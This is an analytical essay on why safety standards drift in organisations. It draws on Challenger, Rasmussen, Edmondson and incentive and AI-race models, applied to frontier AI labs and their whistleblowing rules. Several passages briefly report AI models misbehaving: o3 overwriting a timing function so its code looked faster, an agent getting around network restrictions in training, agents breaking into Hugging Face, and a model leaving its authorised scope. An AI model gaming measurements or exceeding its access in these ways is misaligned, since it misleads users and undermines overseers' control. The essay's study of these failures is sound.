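The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The people on the call compared temperatures only for the flights with damage, which showed no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights reveals one. Field joints were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been a less than 1 per cent chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence,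 because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But NASA was about to launch in temperatures more than 20 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

### What thirty clean runs show

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, described how standards can slip even when nobody sees any damage, a process they called fine-tuning the odds until something breaks. Success makes people think further success is more likely. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly differ, then adjust whatever now looks excessive, which lowers the real chance of success. They keep doing this until a serious failure occurs. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Lessons Learned Murphys Corollary*, people who test aircraft face the same temptation to conclude, after a series of good outcomes, that their criteria for going ahead were too strict.

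Suppose skipping a check before an experiment causes harm once in 100 runs on average. Each run then has a 0.99 chance of going well, so the chance that 30 runs in a row go well is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. Roughly three in four research groups that skip the check will have a clean record after 30 runs, and their members will mistakenly feel they know from experience that it is unnecessary.

A group that has skipped a procedure on 30 runs without harm has learned very little about the risk. If the risk of harm in each run is *p*, the chance of 30 runs without harm is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the group can therefore rule out only rates of harm above about 9.5 per cent. It would need 299 runs without harm to rule out a rate of 1 per cent. Suppose its members initially thought the risk was equally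 likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The 30 runs should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

If a shortcut has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm on each run, the chance of at least one harm over 300 runs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If ten groups do 30 of those runs each, about seven groups will probably see no harm, and each can sincerely report that the shortcut has never caused trouble. A group that hears only about its own experiments is therefore badly placed to judge the risk.

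This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same and that the runs are independent. But each new shortcut can change the risk, so clean runs from before it provide little evidence about the risk after it. The next run may also take place in conditions that none of the earlier ones covered, as Challenger's final launch did.

By the same calculation, NASA's 24 successful flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 12 per cent. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, so they must have based that figure on something other than the flight record. Feynman compared their reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette". The eroded rings were better evidence than the safe landings, because an engineer could measure how much rubber was left.

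### Drift that nobody decides on

NASA held a review before each flight, but in many organisations standards slip without anybody deciding that they should. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied this in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries into British accidents. He argued that a disaster follows an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about hazards build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps had slid before, and local people had complained. Turner's account draws attention to what outsiders know, and to facts that are spread across several organisations and never put together.

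Turner described how warnings accumulate, but he said less about what keeps an organisation moving in the wrong direction. Rasmussen (1997) offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. In his model, work takes place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Because both pressures push towards the safety boundary, these variations add up to a drift in that direction.

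Backup protections can make this drift harder to see. Dropping one of several protections usually has no visible effect, and whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on which shortcuts other people have taken. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen found contributing causes in the ship's design, cargo and passenger management, scheduling and operation. The people responsible were each trying to save money in their own department, and none could see the whole system. He thought that preventing the error that triggers such an accident would only leave another error to trigger it later.

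In Rasmussen's model, a safety campaign counters the drift towards the boundary only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra margin. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* built a simulation from his description and reproduced the drift. This is evidence that the model is coherent, but finding out how often real organisations behave this way would require observing them.

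Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how drift from written procedure can be harmless for years and then kill people within minutes. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook blamed what he called practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". On most days, the units had little to do with one another, and each adapted the rules to its own work. The helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. When the units suddenly depended on one another, people in each assumed that the others were still following the original rules.

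Something similar could happen in a research group without anyone being reckless. The researchers might stop checking a sandbox's network settings because they believe the infrastructure team monitors the traffic, while the infrastructure team stops monitoring it because they believe the researchers check the settings. Each shortcut would be reasonable if the other team still followed its written procedure.

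### When the label fits

These accounts are broad enough to fit almost any accident, so a case should meet three conditions before anyone calls it normalisation of deviance. The group must have had a standard that its members knew, they must have departed from it repeatedly, and they must have come to see the departure as acceptable. The third condition excludes people who hid the departure or never noticed it. PSNet, a patient-safety website, describes this change of view as interpreting potential warnings as consistent with a prevailing belief, when they might have been reasons to abandon it.

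The O-rings pass all three tests. The lab coats at UCLA probably do too, although probably not everyone there knew the standard. On the available evidence, the explosion at Texas Tech does not pass, because the students may never have heard of the spoken limit and nothing suggests that such large batches were routine.

The tests also help in choosing a response. Closer supervision might deter someone who skips a check and conceals it, because they still recognise the standard. People who have normalised the omission have no reason to hide it, so a visitor can often discover it by asking how they do the work. Supervision won't help much if the supervisor also thinks the omission is normal.

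### Hindsight, complexity and ordinary success

People may see normalisation only after an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who did not know, and that they were largely unaware of the effect. This hindsight bias is a serious problem for anyone who reads old memos after a disaster. Rasmussen explained that investigators can always find past lapses because workers practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly.

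In *System Effects*, Vaughan wrote that shuttle parts developed anomalies on every mission, so the O-ring erosion did not look like the danger signal it later seemed. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved flying without a dependable backup ring, remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

But some people were worried at the time. Ray had objected to the joint in 1977. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals. These warnings show that people could see the danger without hindsight, but not how clear it was. Investigators read the memos about O-rings because the O-rings failed, and engineers may have written equally alarming ones about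 parts that never did. To make a fair comparison, one would have to sample the warnings about every part and count how many came true. One can also apply the three tests before an accident, to departures that may never cause one.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems, such as nuclear plants, will sometimes have accidents whatever the culture of the people who run them. The parts of these systems interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody anticipated. Added safeguards can make this worse by adding more parts. If Perrow is right, an investigator who takes every accident as proof of a bad culture will often be wrong.

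Challenger's failure began in one joint, in a way that engineers had described years before, so it was not an accident of that kind. Perrow agreed, but he also rejected Vaughan's explanation. He thought that managers had used their power over the engineers, and that she had wrongly attributed the result to culture. The conference call the night before the launch gives him some support, because Boisjoly never accepted the case for launching and his superiors overrode him. Vaughan's account fits the earlier flights better, because even Boisjoly, who fought hardest against this launch, had accepted some damage on them. He told the commission that bench tests had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

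The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker question whether "deviance" is the right word, since adapting procedures is usually what makes the work succeed. Hollnagel argues that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. A manager who took Vaughan's idea as a reason to punish every deviation could stop useful adaptations and teach people to keep quiet about the rest.

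This is a good argument against treating deviations as misconduct, but it doesn't show that any particular deviation is safe. A shortcut that causes harm once in 100 runs works the other 99 times. Good and bad adaptations can therefore have the same record for a long time, and a group needs evidence besides outcomes to tell them apart. It could measure how close each run came to failing, such as by the rubber left on a ring, or look for an explanation that someone outside the group can check. Before dropping a check, the group could also keep running it for a few hundred more experiments and count the faults it catches.

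## Why speed is rewarded and caution is not

Keeping a check running for a few hundred more experiments takes time that a group could spend on results. Colleagues will see those results within days, but nobody will see an accident that the check prevented. This difference is part of why production pressure, the pressure from deadlines, rivals and budgets to finish sooner, can lead sensible people to neglect safety even when their employer wants them to be careful. Competition can make the employer less careful too.

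### Paying for the work that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort, tᵢ, to put into each task i. The effort has a personal cost C(t) and brings the employer a benefit B(t). The employer sees only a noisy measure of effort, x = t + ε, where ε is random error, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of x. The worker increases effort on each task until one more unit costs as much as the bonus it earns, so αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the marginal cost of effort on that task. The employer can't pay a bonus for a task it can't measure, so the worker does only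 as much of that task as they would do willingly.

The employer looks for the bonus that maximises the total gain to both sides, B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ². The last term is the cost to the worker of having pay depend partly on luck, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best bonus is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

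Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes when the worker does more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, so the employer should reduce the bonus to account for the lost work.

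Suppose a researcher on a flat salary spends 30 hours a week on experiments and 10 on checking them. One more hour of experiments is worth $60 to the lab, and one more hour of checking is worth $120. Changing this routine to t₁ hours of experiments and t₂ hours of checking costs the researcher 5(t₁ − 30)² + 5(t₂ − 10)² + 5(t₁ − 30)(t₂ − 10) dollars in effort. If the lab pays a $60 bonus for each hour's worth of experimental results, the researcher does best by spending 38 hours on experiments and 6 on checking. Visible output rises by more than a quarter, but the lab gains $480 of results and loses $480 of checking, and the researcher puts in $240 of extra effort. Because each extra hour of experiments displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is 60 − 120 × ½, which is zero, even if the lab can measure results perfectly.

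Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered the case where an hour spent on one task leaves one hour less for the other, and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work. Any bonus for the measured work then leads people to stop doing the unmeasured work, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result depends on people enjoying work up to a point and being willing to divide it as their employer asks.

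Frontier labs don't usually pay researchers by the experiment, so the bonus in the model has to represent other rewards for visible results, such as praise or promotion. The model could also describe a lab's dealings with the public. Outsiders can read the evaluations a lab publishes before a release, but they can't see how it tests AI models that only its own staff use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a briefing in which Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the published evaluations might not represent how the labs had actually used them. He thought this was potentially a factor in recent incidents, though he did not point to a specific case.

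One remedy in the model is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A lab could do this by employing safety staff whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But the researcher who built an experiment often knows best where it might go wrong. In Huising's comparison of two groups of compliance staff, researchers also cooperated more willingly with the group that kept doing chores in the laboratory.

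### The shortcut that works at first

Managers can also neglect maintenance because of what they learn from experience. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) tries to explain why so few companies benefit from improvement methods that work well elsewhere. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to semiconductors.

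Repenning and Sterman describe a team's output as depending on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Maintenance, training and documentation keep capability up. A team that cuts them gains working hours immediately and loses capability slowly, a pattern Repenning and Sterman called "better-before-worse". When a team restores this work, its output falls at first and improves later.

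Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them on maintenance. Dropping the maintenance raises its output by a quarter at first, but its capability then falls by 3 per cent a week. After eight weeks the team has produced 13 per cent more than it would have under the old routine, so the change would look good to a manager who reviewed it then. But weekly output falls below the old level in the ninth week, and total output falls behind in the seventeenth.

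In the capability trap, a manager responds to falling output by asking for more effort. People find the time by cutting whatever maintenance is left, so capability falls further. Repenning and Sterman thought managers seldom notice because they can't see everything their staff have given up. In one of their illustrations, a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each person. Staff find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three.

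A research group's capability includes its documentation, its monitoring tools and its knowledge of how its sandboxes work. If these deteriorate, experiments may eventually take longer, which gives the group some evidence that it cut too much. Cuts to safety work produce weaker feedback, because a group that stops testing its sandboxes may have no accident for years.

### Racing a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

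A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added δ to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

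*s* = μ/(*en*)

with a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team wins with *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. In both cases *s* is capped at 1. These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

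| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to take risks. Halving the enmity reduces the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent. Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes chances is less likely to win. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own.

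These percentages come from a model with one race and one winner, in which each unit of safety slows a competitor by the same amount, so they aren't forecasts. Later models differ on how much the size of a disaster would deter competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it has no effect, because each competitor would suffer the disaster whoever caused it, but can avoid the loss from coming second by moving first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment as safety research advances. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all make pausing easier to sustain, but at intermediate levels of danger the firms could settle into either racing or pacing themselves.

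The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors found that ignorance was safest, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Both findings can be right, because knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to hurry, but a team that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival has slowed down too.

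Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, argued that such races need not end in neglect. They let *a* be the value to a company when both it and its rival are careful, *b* when only it is careful, *c* when only the rival is careful, and *d* when neither is. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

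*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose two rival companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. Being careful is then the better choice for a company if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If fines or lost customers reduce the 8 to 4, a likelihood above 40 per cent is enough. But if a company could get 12 by being careless alone, being careless would be the better choice however likely its rival was to be careful.

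Companies can cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain more if all are careful, lose less if they alone are careful, gain less by cheating, and lose more if all are careless. Askell and her co-authors thought that liability, regulation and customers had created many of these conditions in the pharmaceutical industry, which also values speed. They doubted that these pressures were yet strong enough in AI. They also questioned how valuable it is to be first, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes.

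They acknowledged a practical weakness in their analysis. Companies can't respond to cheating unless they can recognise it, and an agreement to develop AI responsibly may not make clear what counts as breaking it.

### Shorter tests and weaker pledges

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted this with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

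This reply is reasonable, because a computer can run many tests overnight that would take people weeks. But automation helps least with faults that nobody has thought to test for. The length of the tests is therefore weak evidence either way, and it would be more useful to know how many serious faults the shorter tests missed.

Some outside testers had only days, but The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean to suggest that it had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1.

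In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. A new clause allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

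In Askell's terms, the clause means OpenAI would lose less by being careful alone, because it can relax its safeguards if the others don't follow. The clause might also discourage rivals from cutting safeguards, since they would know OpenAI could respond. But weaker safeguards at OpenAI would endanger the public as well as disadvantage its competitors. OpenAI would also be judging whether the conditions were met when a rival's release gave it a reason to hurry.

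Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for this condition is that if careful companies stop while others continue, less careful companies will set the pace of development.

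That could well be true, but it makes the commitment weakest where the race model predicts the most danger. In the model's full-information case, a team with a large lead can be safe and still win, even without a promise to pause. Such a promise would change a team's conduct most when a rival was close behind.

### How the pressure reaches one researcher

Equity, launch dates, computing time and credit could all bring a company's incentives into a researcher's decision about whether to stop an experiment. However, there is little public evidence about how frontier labs decide on bonuses and promotions.

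Equity should in principle encourage caution, because owners lose money when the company does badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom used ownership to explain why fast-food franchisees could have strong sales incentives while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had none. Franchisees have a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they also own it. But an employee at a large lab owns a tiny share, and one more safety check hardly changes its value. Shareholders also can't lose more than their stake, however much harm the company does to others. Equity can also give staff a reason to keep quiet.

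Launch dates put the most pressure on whatever work comes last. If a model's training overruns by two weeks and the launch date stays the same, a three-week safety test becomes a one-week test, without anyone having to decide that safety matters less. If the testers ask for more time, they will seem to be the ones delaying the launch.

When computing time is scarce, a researcher who stops a run even briefly to investigate an alert may have to wait days for another turn on the machines while colleagues use them. In the multitask model, an employer can encourage a task by reducing what people give up to do it. A lab could do this cheaply by letting a run keep its place in the queue when someone stops it for safety reasons.

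Researchers also tend to get credit for successful experiments, which carry their names, but not for accidents they prevented. Repenning and Sterman's "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened" takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. A project leader at one of the companies they studied admitted to having risen by rescuing troubled projects, because "Our [company] culture rewards the heroes." If such people promote others like themselves, the company may end up with senior managers who are very good at handling emergencies but have little experience preventing them.

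### When caution pays

In the race model, safety reduces speed, but some of Repenning and Sterman's cases suggest that this is often wrong over a longer period. The chemical company DuPont found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to plant value, while its plants ran less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. DuPont used a role-playing game to teach staff why planned maintenance would raise costs before it reduced them. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not.

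BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. Repenning and Sterman chose these success stories as illustrations, and plants that volunteer for a programme may already have better managers. Still, the cases show that a plant can become both safer and more productive if its managers tolerate worse figures for a while.

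Checks can save AI researchers time in the same way. If a reviewer finds a loophole in a training environment before training begins, the group can fix it without discarding a run in which the model has learned to cheat. Checks can also find faults that matter to customers. Programmers, for example, would not want to pay for a model that makes its code appear faster than it is. The Decoder reported that METR saw o3 do this by overwriting a timing function during METR's three weeks with the model.

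Customers press developers for safety less reliably when the harm falls on somebody else. Askell and her co-authors pointed out that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A customer would soon notice a model that writes broken code, but could not detect an insecure sandbox in the developer's research network.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a lab in a close race will sometimes accept substantial delays. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its network restrictions during training, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company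 would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

These decisions count against the claim that competition always overrides caution. However, they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when caution may have been in the company's commercial interest because another breach could have harmed it far more than a delay. A pause after a near miss unknown to outsiders would be better evidence that the company valued safety for its own sake, but OpenAI had let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

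Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments comes closer to that test because it began in April, before the company disclosed its own breaches in July. But safety and commercial interest still overlapped, since faulty environments can also make a model less useful to customers.

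## Why people stay silent or speak up

A lab's leaders can pause work over a danger only if they hear about it. Suppose a researcher notices that an AI agent in a test keeps contacting a server it has no reason to use. She may take this for a network fault rather than a safety problem. If she does see it as a safety problem, she may decide not to mention it. If she mentions it, her manager may pass it on as "some unusual traffic, probably harmless". The report may then go to the team that maintains the server, which repairs it and closes the ticket. If a concern has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of these four points, it has only a 41 per cent chance of reaching someone who can stop the test.

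In earlier accidents, concerns stalled at each of these points. Staff at Chernobyl thought their test was purely electrical. At Los Alamos, Schreiber knew enough to protest but kept quiet. Thiokol described hot gas getting past a seal as "not desirable" but acceptable. NASA's shuttle managers never learned of the launch constraint. Some signals at OpenAI in 2026 also did not reach the company's leaders.

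Silence is hardest to study when people don't recognise a problem, because they never decide to be silent about it. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, and her colleague Anita Tucker studied something close to this among nurses at nine hospitals. Each nurse ran into a problem nearly once an hour, usually a missing supply or piece of information. The nurses worked around 93 per cent of these problems, and told someone who might have been able to fix the cause about only 7 per cent. These were experienced nurses at hospitals with a reputation for good nursing, but they were busy and saw coping as part of the job. A researcher who restarts a malfunctioning sandbox and goes back to work is doing much the same.

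### More errors on better-led wards

Edmondson's 1996 study found more drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork, although she had expected fewer. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days. Units whose staff thought the nurse manager was a good coach tended to have more errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

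Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report their mistakes. Sicker patients did not explain the difference. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the error rates. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only because somebody had reported them, but at 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. If the better-led units had simply made more mistakes, more errors should have appeared in their charts. But with only eight units, the gap between the two correlations could easily be chance, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected.

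Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reported that nurse managers in the punitive hospital units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that these differences existed at the level of groups of roughly four to 20 people, not the hospital as a whole. A lab therefore can't assume that one team is frank because another is. If its leaders rank teams by how few incidents they report, they may praise the team that is most afraid to report them.

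The openness she had seen on some wards is now usually called psychological safety, the shared belief that a team member can admit an error or raise a doubt without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, measured it at an office furniture company. She asked 427 members of 51 teams whether they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also reported how much their team sought feedback, discussed errors and looked for information, which she called learning behaviour. Managers who received each team's work also rated the team.

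In Edmondson's study, psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation between teams in members' ratings of their team's learning behaviour, and 35 per cent in outside managers' ratings. The lower figure is more trustworthy because different people rated safety and learning. When Edmondson also included the leader's coaching, the team's resources and its confidence in its own ability, only psychological safety still significantly predicted learning. Teams that learned more got better performance ratings from outside. After she controlled for learning, psychological safety did not significantly predict those ratings, so it seems to have helped performance only where people used it to ask questions and admit errors.

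The survey covered a single period, so some teams may have felt safe because they were already doing well. It also measured how well teams satisfied their customers, which is quite different from preventing accidents.

### Beliefs that nobody states

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, attributed the spread of silence through a whole organisation to managers' fear of negative feedback and their unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way don't ask for bad news and react badly when they get it. Staff then stop offering it, and the managers mistake their silence for agreement.

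Silence can also spread by rumour. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, gives the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards fails to get an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, correctly or not, and tell others that people who object are punished. The managers may have had a different reason, but the rumour discourages others from speaking up just as a real punishment would.

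Some people keep quiet even though they have never seen anyone suffer for speaking up. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used four studies to examine the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. These include the beliefs that a boss will take criticism of a project personally, that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you shouldn't go over your boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms your career. People who hold these beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the finding that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place".

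The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is probably the most harmful one in an AI lab. One strange transcript proves very little, and a researcher may not be able to reproduce the behavior. Boisjoly had years of evidence about O-rings and still could not quantify his concern. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm should help, because people no longer need a finished argument to raise a doubt. But the limit applies only to severe alerts, and many worries first come up in casual conversation, such as over lunch.

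The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by what they do with bad news. In a pathological organisation, people use information as a weapon in power struggles. In a bureaucratic one, they protect their department and use the standard channels, even when those are too slow. In a generative one, they get the information to whoever needs it. *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, by Geraghty, reproduces a table in which pathological organisations "shoot" the messenger, bureaucratic ones neglect the messenger, and generative ones train people to bring bad news.

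Westrum's example of a generative response is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts, which discovered in 1999 that two pathologists had misread 20 of 279 prostate biopsies. The hospital announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more, and sent patients 88,000 letters explaining what had happened. It reported no measurable loss of business. A bureaucratic hospital might have corrected only the 20 diagnoses. Similarly, a lab that finds a loophole in one training environment can repair only that environment or also search all the others for the same fault.

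These categories are easy to apply to an organisation once its failure is public, and Edmondson's study of wards suggests that one employer can contain all three. They work better for classifying single events, such as how the organisation treated each of the last ten people who brought bad news.

### Equity, open letters and the law

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in the documents. The company then released most former employees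 from the agreement.

Altman's reply doesn't resolve much, because a threat can keep people silent without ever being carried out. The agreements also affected people who had no plans to leave, since anyone wondering how a former colleague had been treated would hear nothing.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. All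 four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. A later employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), addressed the speed of AI development.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and report to directors every quarter. The updates let the person find out if a report has gone to the wrong team.

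The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices the strange traffic may not qualify. The law also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, which excludes reports to newspapers and outside evaluators.

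European protection is broader. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former workers. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and people may go public in some circumstances, such as when danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of the Act, and these rules will probably do little to help a researcher employed in San Francisco.

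Anonymous channels also work badly in small groups. If only three people knew about an experiment, a manager can guess who reported it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

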